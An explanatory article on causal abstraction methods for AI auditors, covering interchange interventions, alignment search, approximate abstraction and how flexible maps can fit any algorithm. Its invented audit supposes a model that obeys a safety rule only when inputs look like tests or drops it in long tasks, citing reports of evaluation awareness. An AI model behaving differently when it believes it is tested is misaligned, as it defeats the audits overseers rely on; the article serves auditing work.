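# Decision-relevant and epistemically complete causal abstractions for AI auditors

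## What an auditor must decide before naming internal variables

A neural network computes a very large number of intermediate quantities as it turns an input into an output. An AI audit checks whether such a model is safe to use. Most audits cover only outputs, but some auditors now examine the intermediate quantities too. There are too many to read one by one. A layer of a large language model may compute several thousand numbers for each fragment of text, and if a layer had 4,000 numbers that could only be on or off, the number of possible states would have more than 1,200 digits.

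The auditor groups the network's internal states and names the groups, for instance "the input looks like a test" and "the input looks like ordinary use". A causal abstraction is a small causal model whose variables stand for such groups. Changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

Which network states belong together depends on what the auditor will use the groups for, since nothing in the network settles it. An epistemically complete (or simply "complete") abstraction keeps every distinction that affects the network's behaviour, so it stays faithful whatever anyone later uses it for. An auditor who just needs to choose between actions, such as releasing the model or withholding it, can use a decision-relevant abstraction, which keeps only the distinctions that change which action is best. This abstraction is usually smaller, but it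 can go out of date when the available actions change.

### Who audits, and what an audit can lead to

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside experts to check developers' safety claims with access to confidential material, including model internals. They found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. Evaluations with more access can still exclude the internals. For example, METR (2026), a research nonprofit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June through the company's programming interface, with access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering.

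OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Goodfire's task is the closest to the subject here. Its researchers will analyse model internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff, according to the OpenAI description quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and promises access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research accused OpenAI in December of withholding access it had promised, and that OpenAI's research chief rejected the account.

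These auditors advise the developer, which makes the decisions. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI rules on each request for further access and may ask for redactions, while the full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The developer can then release the model, postpone the release, or make the model decline certain tasks for the general public, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. It can also retrain the model. The research institute Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Finally, the developer can alter an internal component directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists editing stored knowledge and steering internal states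 among the safety uses of interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks.

### Variables, interventions and causal models

A micro-variable is a fine-grained quantity in the network. The usual example is the vector of activations at one layer, which is the list of numbers that layer computes for a given input. A macro-variable has few values, each representing a group of micro-variable states. The auditor constructs it by coarsening, which means merging the micro-variable's values into these groups. An alignment map is the rule that assigns internal states to the macro-variable's values.

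Any grouping of a network's internal states yields a macro-variable, even an arbitrary one. For example, an auditor could sort activation vectors by whether their first entry is positive. The auditor needs interventions to find out whether a grouping picks out something that has a causal role in the network.

In an intervention, an auditor sets a variable from outside and observes what changes. Suppose a pattern of activations appears whenever a model refuses a dangerous request. The pattern may cause the refusal, or the alarming words in the request may cause both separately. If the pattern and the refusal always occur together, observing more refusals will not distinguish these explanations. The auditor can distinguish them by erasing the pattern while leaving the request unchanged. If the refusal disappears, the pattern helped cause it. A common variant, the interchange intervention, copies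 an internal state from one input's run into another's.

A causal model collects claims of this kind. It has a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for each variable that gives its value (or the probabilities of its values) given the values of its direct causes. An auditor can use the model to predict the effects of an intervention nobody has tried yet, which a table of past correlations does not allow.

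Observation does help build the groups. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, restate a theorem by Chalupka and colleagues. For almost all probability distributions, two values of a cause that look alike in observational data are also alike under intervention. An analyst can therefore group values using observational data, then run one experiment per group instead of one per value. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, and Kinney and Watson point out that the result matters only to someone who accepts that way of counting distributions. A more practical problem for an auditor is missing data. If every recorded input contains some telltale phrase, the record has no data on inputs without it, and there is nothing to group until someone removes the phrase.

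### Two rules for merging states

Kinney and Watson compare two merging rules, one for each aim. The causal rule is Chalupka and colleagues'. It merges two values of a cause, c₁ and c₂, when setting the cause to either gives every possible effect e the same probability:

p(e | do(c₁)) = p(e | do(c₂)) for every e,

where "do" marks an intervention. The rule contains no goals and no preferences.

Kinney and Watson's own pragmatic rule assumes that an agent is about to set the cause and assigns a utility, a number for how good the result is, to each pair of cause and effect. The expected utility of a setting is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the effects. The rule merges two settings if both have the highest expected utility available or if neither does.

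Their example is a person deciding whether to smoke and, if so, which brand. The probabilities below are theirs, and the last column follows from the utilities they assign.

| Choice | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
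| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

The causal rule keeps the two brands separate because 0.026 and 0.024 differ. The pragmatic rule merges them because both are worse than not smoking. Among the effects, the causal rule merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later, since the two have equal probabilities in every row. The pragmatic rule merges outcomes only where their utilities agree, so it keeps these two separate, as their utilities for a non-smoker are −1,000 and 2,050. An auditor could have the same problem with the causal rule if a model leaks a password exactly as often as it prints a blank line, whatever its internal state, because the rule would treat the two as one outcome.

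Kinney and Watson's rule sorts all settings into the best and the rest. They present the brands as merged because the difference between them is trivial, but the rule doesn't test how close they are. A third brand that killed nearly everyone before 50 would be merged with the other two, and a smoker who had ruled out quitting could not use the merged variable to choose among them. The causal rule also has a weakness, because it requires exact equality, which measured probabilities almost never show. In practice, somebody has to choose a tolerance.

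Both rules require information from the auditor before any grouping can start. For the causal rule, the auditor must list the effects that count and the interventions to try. An abstraction is complete only relative to that list and a stated range of inputs. For the pragmatic rule, the auditor must specify a decision problem: a set of actions, a set of possible states, a utility for each action in each state, and probabilities for the states and for what the auditor will observe. Interpretability researchers debate the same choice on a larger scale, as ambitious versus pragmatic interpretability.

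### The example audit

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A developer has trained a language model to obey a safety rule, such as never revealing customers' private data. The model obeys the rule in every test. An auditor with access to the model's internals must recommend releasing it, restricting its release (fewer users, narrower tasks, closer monitoring) or withholding it, and the developer will follow the recommendation. Four mechanisms could explain the good test results.

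Under mechanism A, the network represents the rule and applies it. Under B, it reacts to a surface cue present in all current uses, perhaps a standard phrase in each request's instructions. Under C, it follows the rule only when the input looks like a test. Under D, it stops following the rule in long tasks.

C and D have counterparts in real systems. For C, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behavior. For D, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and added monitoring.

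The auditor assigns a probability to each mechanism and a utility to each pair of action and mechanism. Utilities are in arbitrary units, and withholding is the baseline, with a utility of zero.

| Mechanism | Probability | Release | Restricted release | Withhold | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: represents the rule | 0.50 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Release |
| B: reacts to a surface cue | 0.30 | 8 | 6 | 0 | Release |
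| C: obeys only in apparent tests | 0.15 | −40 | 2 | 0 | Restrict |
| D: drops the rule in long tasks | 0.05 | −60 | −10 | 0 | Withhold |

An auditor who had to choose without looking inside would compare expected utilities. Release has an expected utility of 0.50 × 10 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.15 × (−40) + 0.05 × (−60) = −1.6, compared with 3 + 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 4.6 for restricted release and 0 for withholding. The auditor would therefore choose restricted release. Release is the best action under two mechanisms with a combined probability of 0.80, but its expected losses under the other two outweigh its expected gains.

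The mechanism is a macro-variable with four values. Unlike an activation vector, it stays fixed across inputs once training is over, and each of its values stands for many possible arrangements of weights and activations. Whether four is the right number depends on the merging rule.

For a complete abstraction, the auditor compares the model's behavior under interventions. The comparison starts with a short test that contains the cue, and each later row changes one thing about that test.

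| Condition | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | obeys | obeys | obeys | obeys |
| Remove the cue | obeys | breaks rule | obeys | obeys |
| Make the input look like ordinary use | obeys | obeys | breaks rule | obeys |
| Lengthen the task | obeys | obeys | obeys | breaks rule |

No two columns are the same, so all four mechanisms stay separate. Only the second row separates A from B. If the auditor had not thought of removing the cue, their columns would match, and an abstraction complete relative to the remaining rows would merge A and B.

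The decision-relevant grouping comes from the last column of the utility table. Release is the best action under A and B, restriction under C and withholding under D, so the grouping has three values: {A, B}, {C} and {D}. The auditor doesn't need to tell A from B to choose among these actions. Release is worth 2 points less under B than under A, but it still beats restriction by 2, and the distinction would matter only if the value of release under B fell below 6.

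That conclusion holds only while every use of the model contains the cue. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse when an important assumption fails. An auditor who merges A with B should therefore state the assumption that the cue is always present.

The grouping also depends on whose utilities are in the table. A developer that gave the harm less weight, and valued release under C at 3 instead of −40, would want to release there too and would group C with A and B. Since the developer makes the final decision and the public bears part of the harm, choosing the utilities is a substantive judgment. An auditor using the causal rule can merge without making that judgment, but anyone who acts on the result will have to make it.

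### Signals and levers

An auditor can use an internal variable as a signal, reading it before acting, or as a lever, setting its value. Among the safety uses that Barez and colleagues survey, monitoring relies on signals, while knowledge editing and steering rely on levers. Editing alters what the network has stored, and steering typically adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs.

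A variable can help an auditor detect a mechanism even if changing that variable would not affect the model's behavior. Suppose the training that produced mechanism C also left a faint pattern in the activations that has no influence on the output. An auditor could detect this pattern with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations, and treat it as a warning sign of C. Erasing the pattern would not change the output, so the model would go on breaking the rule in ordinary use.

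In the reverse case, the network has an internal variable for "this looks like a test" that responds to test inputs in the same way under all four mechanisms. An auditor who reads this variable learns nothing about which mechanism the model has. Yet under C, holding the variable permanently at "test" would make the model obey everywhere.

The two roles also require different evidence. A signal only has to correlate reliably with the mechanism in the conditions where the auditor will read it, but a lever has to change the behaviour, which only an intervention can establish. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers must consider carefully what follows from the mere presence of information in a network. A probe that reads "test" off the activations with perfect accuracy shows that the information is there, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

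Auditors also use interventions to find signals, which can blur the distinction between signals and levers. When the auditor removes the cue in the laboratory and checks whether the model still obeys, the removal is an intervention, but its result is a signal because it shows whether B is true. The cue would be a lever if the developer changed it in the released product, for example by inserting the phrase into every request. A signal's value of information is the gain from seeing it before choosing an action.

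The right grouping can be reversed depending on whether a variable is a signal or a lever. In Kinney and Watson's example the cause is a lever, since the person decides whether to smoke. In the example audit the mechanism has so far been only a signal. Suppose the auditor could have the model retrained to install any of the four mechanisms, at no cost, and then choose the best action. Mechanisms A, B, C and D would be worth 10, 8, 2 and 0. Only A reaches the maximum, so Kinney and Watson's rule gives the groups {A} and {B, C, D}. An auditor who can only read the mechanism may instead merge A with B, but must keep B, C and D apart.

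Using one grouping for the other job can lose points. An auditor who directed the retraining with the reading groups would see no difference between A and B, and might stop at 8 points when 10 were available. An auditor who used the setting groups and learned only that the mechanism was not A would have to treat B, C and D alike. Restriction has the highest expected utility for the three together, but it gives up 2 points if the truth is B and 10 if it is D.

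## Building a causal abstraction meant for any use

An auditor who does not yet know which decisions a variable will inform cannot group its values by utility and has to use the causal rule instead. For a neural network, the auditor first applies this rule by grouping states that have the same effects, then writes a small causal model whose variables are the groups, searches the network for internal states that match them, and measures how far the match is from exact.

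### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning is a method for building such groups from data. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) explains it with small black-and-white images in place of activations. A viewer, which could be a person or a single neuron, either responds to an image or does not. Some images contain a horizontal bar, some a vertical bar and some both. The horizontal bar makes a response more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on the response, but the hidden event that puts it in the image also makes a response more likely, so the vertical bar and the response are correlated.

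To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the hidden event happens half the time. When it doesn't happen, the probability of a response is 0.1 for an image with no horizontal bar and 0.4 for an image with one. When it does, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8.

| Image | Response probability when the image occurs naturally | Response probability when someone paints the image |
|---|---|---|
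| No bars | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Painting a bar into the image does not change the hidden event, so each figure in the last column is an average over the event happening and not happening, for example (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3. Observation alone gives four groups of images, while intervention gives two, distinguished only by the horizontal bar. The vertical bar is a good predictor of the outcome, but adding or removing it does not change the outcome's probability.

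The analyst can get from four groups to two by merging observed groups, without splitting any. Chalupka and colleagues call this result, which Kinney and Watson restate, the Causal Coarsening Theorem. The analyst runs one experiment per observed group, merges the groups whose results agree, labels the images accordingly and trains a neural network on the labels to classify new images. A grid of 10 by 10 pixels allows more than 10³⁰ different images, but four experiments are enough here if the analyst repeats each one often enough to estimate a probability.

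The proof treats every possible probability distribution as a point in a space. The theorem fails only where two images with different effects have exactly the same observed probability. Distributions with such a match satisfy a polynomial equation in the coordinates of the space, and the solutions of that equation have no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. In the example, the theorem fails if the natural response probability for a vertical bar alone is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Images with only a vertical bar then have the same observed probability as images with only a horizontal bar, although painting the first kind gives 0.25 and painting the second gives 0.6. An analyst who experimented on one kind would assign the wrong result to the other.

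Although exact ties have zero volume, near-ties have positive volume, and an analyst with only a few hundred records cannot tell 0.40 from 0.41. The analyst can therefore make the same mistake in cases that the theorem covers. Training also makes ties less of a coincidence, because a developer who trains a model until it obeys in every test pushes the observed probabilities towards equality, whatever mechanism produces them.

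Chalupka and colleagues' own experiment needed more than one round of interventions. They trained a network on labels from the procedure and used it to make image edits meant to switch the response on or off. Almost 40% of the edits failed at first, but about 6% failed after twenty rounds of testing edits and retraining on the results.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) later extended the method to group effects as well as causes, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extended the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins. An auditor would need the second extension because activations are continuous. Someone would then have to choose the bin width, which serves as the tolerance.

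### From groups to a causal model

The next step requires slightly more than equal probabilities. Suppose two internal states each make a model refuse half of all requests, but opposite halves. The causal rule merges them because their refusal rates are equal, but no one could predict from the merged state whether the model will refuse a particular request. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) shows that merging the levels of a treatment yields a causal abstraction when the merged levels give the same outcome in every individual case. For a network that always computes the same output from the same input, each input is a case.

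The formal condition goes back to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Call the network L, for low level, and the small causal model H, for high level. One translation, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the small model. Another, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the small model. In the notation of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, H is faithful to L when

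τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i)) for every permitted intervention i,

where "Solve" means the values that all the variables take once the intervention is in place. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the two sides as two routes to the same place. On the left, the auditor intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, the auditor translates the intervention and carries it out in the small model. If the results always agree, the auditor can use the small model to predict what an intervention on the network will do.

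Both translations come from the alignment map. Constructive abstraction is the version most useful for networks. It gives each high-level variable its own cluster of network quantities and a rule that maps settings of the cluster to values of the variable. The auditor ignores any quantities left over. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues show that any such map can be broken into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values.

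One network in Geiger and colleagues' paper is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each off (0) or on (1), and its output is 1 only if both are on. Two neurons, Y₁ and Y₂, lie between the inputs and the output.

| First input | Second input | Y₁ | Y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 |

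The network computes 1.28 × Y₁ + 0.60 × Y₂ and outputs 1 when the sum is exactly 2 (all figures here are rounded). The obvious high-level model has two variables, A for "the first input is on" and B for "the second input is on", and outputs 1 when both are 1.

Neither neuron corresponds to A or to B, because each neuron responds to both inputs. The two neurons together hold the information at a tilt of 20 degrees. Turning the axes back gives two new coordinates:

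a = 0.94 × Y₁ − 0.34 × Y₂ and b = 0.34 × Y₁ + 0.94 × Y₂.

For every input, a equals A and b equals B, so the alignment map can map a to A and b to B. Older definitions could not express this because they required non-overlapping clusters of neurons. Geiger and colleagues solve this by first rewriting the network in the new coordinates and then applying the definition.

The auditor can now give the network the input (1, 0) and intervene to set b to 1. On the first route, a stays at 1, the neurons move to 1.28 and 0.60, and the network outputs 1. On the second route, the intervention translates into "set B to 1". A is already 1, so the high-level model also outputs 1 and the routes agree. To check the condition fully, the auditor would consider three options for each of A and B (leave it alone, set it to 0, or set it to 1) and try all nine combinations on each of the four inputs. All 36 checks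 succeed because the sum the network computes is a + b.

Coarser models of the same network can also pass. A single variable that counts how many inputs are on (0, 1 or 2) predicts the output just as well. A variable for "at least one input is on" fails because, when an auditor sets it to "yes", the output still depends on whether one input or both are on, so no rule in the high-level model can predict the output correctly every time.

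### Finding the matching states in a network

The map for this network follows from its weights, but nobody can read such a map off the weights of a trained language model. The auditor therefore guesses a high-level model and uses interchange interventions to search for internal states that fit it. The auditor runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations at a chosen place. The auditor then runs the network on another input, the base, replaces part of the activations at that place with the recorded ones, and lets the network finish. To make the matching change in the high-level model, the auditor runs it on the base with the corresponding variable set to its value for the source. The test succeeds if the network's output agrees with the high-level model's.

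Suppose an auditor of the two-input network wrongly assumes that Y₁ stands for A and Y₂ for B. If the base input is (1, 0) and the source input is (0, 1), copying Y₂ from the source run into the base run should combine A = 1 with B = 1 and give an output of 1. Instead, both neurons end up at 0.94, a state that no input produces, and the network's sum is 1.77. The output is 0, so the test fails.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that succeed. There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source from four inputs. When the auditor copies Y₂, 13 of the 16 outputs match, an IIA of 81%. That is a high score for a wrong map, but a network that always output 0 would score 75%, because the high-level model predicts 0 in 12 of the 16 cases. When the auditor copies b instead, all 16 match. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy, so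 only pairs of different inputs test the map.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds tilted coordinates like a and b automatically. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a high-level variable, a place in the network (a layer and a position in the text) and a number of coordinates, k, for the variable to occupy.
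2. The program runs the network on a base and a source, and rotates both activation vectors into new coordinates.
3. It copies k of the new coordinates from the source into the base, reverses the rotation and lets the network finish.
4. It compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch. The network and the high-level model stay fixed throughout.
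5. After many repetitions, the auditor measures IIA, preferably on pairs that the search did not use.

For the two-input network, k is 1 and the search only has to find the angle, which is 20 degrees. In a large model, the rotation acts on thousands of coordinates, and the auditor has to try different values of k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids this manual search by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, which controls how much of it comes from the source. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS more generally, with any reversible transformation in place of the rotation. Each high-level variable gets its own coordinates, and the remaining coordinates hold activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

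In a larger example from Geiger and colleagues, a network takes two pairs of shapes as input and must output "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The natural high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for either variable, and 531,441 combinations when each variable has its own source. Geiger and colleagues built one network by hand to implement this model, and it passes every test. They also trained a network on the same task. Its weights did not indicate how it solved the task, but DAS found a rotation under which the same high-level model fits. Auditors of a language model cannot enumerate every input, so they have to sample bases and sources.

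A perfect score can still leave structure hidden. The original DAS experiments found perfect alignments for a variable encoding whether two objects are equal and for another encoding whether one word's meaning entails another's. On closer inspection, the entailment variable split into parts that encoded the identity of each word, but the equality variable did not split into parts for its two objects. A perfect score also doesn't rule out other high-level models. In the small network discussed earlier, for example, a model that uses the number of inputs that are on also fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines a perfect score as agreement under all possible interventions. Tests on a sample of interventions can support the claim that a model meets this standard, but they can't establish it.

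### Measuring an inexact match

The condition for a causal abstraction either holds or fails, and for a trained network it will usually fail somewhere. Approximate abstraction replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. Geiger and colleagues' definition has three ingredients: a distance between two states of the high-level model, a probability for each intervention, and a way of summarizing the distances, such as their average. With the average, the error is

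E[d(τ(Solve(L under i)), Solve(H under ω(i)))],

where d is the distance and E is the average over interventions, weighted by their probabilities.

One of their examples compares ordinary addition with a cruder version that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 and 15, the crude version gives 10 + 10 = 20. The true sum is 32, which rounds down to 30, so the error is 10. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and otherwise 0. If all pairs of last digits are equally likely, the error is 10 in 45 cases out of 100, so the average error is 4.5.

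*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error instead of the average. In the addition example, the largest error is 10. The average suits an auditor who will make many small predictions, because the errors can even out. The largest error is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release a model, if one bad failure could make the release a mistake. Finding it in a large network means searching a vast number of interventions, and a sample of them gives only a lower bound on the largest error.

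IIA is also approximate. It averages outputs scored as right or wrong, so it ignores how wrong an output is, and its value depends on which pairs the auditor tests. The average can also hide which inputs an alignment is faithful on. Li and colleagues found an alignment with an IIA of about 0.78 that was faithful mainly on one identifiable kind of input.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* shows that, under certain conditions, an approximate abstraction of one low-level model is an exact abstraction of a similar one. The auditor then has a correct account of a network slightly different from the one awaiting release. Whether the difference matters depends on how someone intends to use the account, which the error measure doesn't reflect.

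### A variable with no single effect

Some mismatches come from the macro-variable itself, so no high-level rule can remove them. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this with total cholesterol, which they treat as the sum of LDL and HDL. Researchers once regarded the total as an important cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that changed it. Some experiments found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found the opposite.

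Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the two components of total cholesterol, LDL and HDL. They cite the American Heart Association for the medical consensus that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. For example, a patient with an LDL level of 120 and an HDL level of 50 has a total of 170. If one diet adds 20 to LDL and another adds 20 to HDL, both raise the total to 190, but the first increases the risk of heart disease and the second lowers it. Setting total cholesterol to 190 therefore has no single effect on heart disease risk.

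The formal condition fails here because two different interventions on the body translate into the same intervention on the total. The high-level model can assign only one result to that intervention, but the low-level model has two, so at least one of the low-level results must disagree with it. A bigger trial would not help, because if it mixed the two diets, it might find no average effect even though each diet had one. The solution is to treat LDL and HDL as separate variables again.

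Adding quantities together can be valid. Beckers and Halpern discuss a linear system with many causes and many effects, in which the average of the causes is a valid macro-variable for predicting the average of the effects. Every cause has the same total influence on the effects, so it doesn't matter which cause an intervention raises. Adding LDL and HDL is a mistake because they have opposite influences. An auditor could make the same error with a "caution" score that adds activity for "this request looks dangerous" to activity for "this user has permission". If the first makes the model refuse and the second makes it comply, raising the score has no predictable effect on refusals.

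### Outcomes, inputs and permitted interventions

If the only outcome of interest were the reading on a test that measures total cholesterol, LDL and HDL would be interchangeable, and total cholesterol would be a good variable. Similarly, an auditor who records only whether a model obeys a rule can merge two internal states that lead to differently worded refusals. The merged variable won't help a later auditor explain why some refusals are rude, even though nothing was wrong with the original tests.

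The range of inputs matters just as much. Suppose the second input of the two-input network is on in every test. Then B never changes, and a model in which the output equals A passes every test. The example audit has the same weakness, because mechanisms A and B behave identically as long as the surface cue is present. Interchange interventions do not solve this problem, because they can only copy states that some tested input has produced. In Geiger and colleagues' construction, the alignment map is undefined for other states.

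Permitted interventions are easier to overlook. The number of inputs that are on is a faithful variable if the auditor always sets a and b together, but not if the auditor may set a alone, because setting a to 1 makes the number 1 or 2 depending on b. Beckers and Halpern give a physical example in which an object has a mass, a speed and a height, and a high-level model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. The abstraction works if every intervention sets all three quantities, because that fixes both energies. Changing only the mass alters both energies by amounts that depend on the speed and the height, so no intervention on the energies corresponds to that change.

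Permitting too few interventions has the opposite effect and lets models with little in common count as equivalent. Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which one variable causes another with a model in which the two are independent. They allow only interventions on the cause in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. Under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, each model is then a valid transformation of the other, even though only the first has a causal link.

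Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in response by deriving the translation of interventions from the translation of states, so nobody can separately choose a convenient translation of interventions. Their "strong" abstraction also requires every possible high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart. It does not strictly require a separate cluster for each variable, and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples without such clusters.

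Even a strong abstraction covers only low-level interventions that translate into high-level ones. Changing half of a cluster of neurons usually doesn't. If a developer later edits a few of those neurons to fix an unrelated fault, the auditor's model gives no prediction for the result, and the auditor has to run new tests that include that edit.

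## How an abstraction meant for any use can mislead an auditor

An abstraction can pass its interchange tests and still lead an auditor to the wrong recommendation. A flexible enough alignment map will fit hypotheses unrelated to how the network works. A high average test score can hide failures on the few inputs that matter, and a small error can reverse the choice between two actions. Even a faithful abstraction can waste an auditor's time if it contains distinctions that don't help in choosing among the available actions.

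### Maps that fit any algorithm

The two-input network adds a and b, which record whether each input is on, and outputs 1 when the sum is 2. It never compares the inputs with each other. Suppose an auditor proposes an algorithm with two variables, First ("the first input is on") and Differ ("the inputs differ"), which outputs 1 when First is 1 and Differ is 0. This algorithm gives the right output for every input, and the following map aligns it with the network.

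| Network state (a, b) | First | Differ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To copy Differ from one run into another, the auditor translates both states into First and Differ, makes the copy and translates the result back. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the result is First = 1 and Differ = 0, which is the state (1, 1). The network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. The prediction is correct for all 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 100% even though the network doesn't make this comparison.

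The map works because it can swap the labels of two states and leave the other two unchanged, which a rotation can't do. If Differ has to occupy one rotated coordinate, the network's sum for the pair above can't exceed about 1.21 at any angle, and it has to reach 2.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

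- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify the network's input, and the third lets it select activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The map itself then carries out the algorithm's computation. The assumptions are not demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely satisfy the second before training, if rounding is ignored.

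Their experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. In one experiment, a small network had to do a version of Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing two pairs of items. IIA for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but did not fall with non-linear maps. The most flexible map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

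In another experiment, language models from the Pythia family completed sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm had a single inner variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. On the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out tests, so an auditor who also used held-out tests would still have seen the high scores.

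The theorem does not guarantee that a search will find the map, or that a map fitted to limited data will work on new inputs. For an algorithm that first copies one of the items, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their non-linear map was too small.

### What justifies a restriction

Allowing only linear maps makes the test informative again, because a linear map can fail. The usual justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. Many interpretability methods rely on this hypothesis, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of exceptions. If a model encodes "this looks like a test" non-linearly, an auditor who searches only for linear encodings may wrongly conclude that the variable is absent. But if the auditor allows any encoding,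 they may find the variable even in a model that has learned nothing.

The intended use can also justify the restriction. If the developer will monitor the model with linear probes and steer it by adding vectors, a linear map describes what the developer can read and change. But relying on this reason means giving up part of the claim that the abstraction serves any use.

An auditor can also check how much of the score comes from the map itself by repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence about what training produced. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the two scores would differ clearly with linear maps but barely with the most flexible map.

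Many explanations can satisfy even a strict rule about maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. They matched variables to groups of neurons, without rotations or other changes of coordinates. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

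When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. These results come from toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but they want evidence before anyone assumes so.

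If two explanations recommend the same edit and predict the same result, an auditor can use either. This is the case for saying that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts behaviour and helps people control it. But the choice matters when the explanations disagree about an edit that someone plans to make. Suppose the two-input network receives (0, 1) and the auditor switches on the variable for the first input. With the coordinates a and b, b stays at 1, so the state becomes (1, 1) and the output is 1. With First and Differ, Differ stays at 1, so the state becomes (1, 0) and the output is 0. Each prediction is right for its own intervention, because one map holds b fixed and the other holds Differ fixed. A developer who adds a fixed vector that raises a by 1 will get an output of 1. The auditor should therefore report the actual change to the activations along with the variable's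 name.

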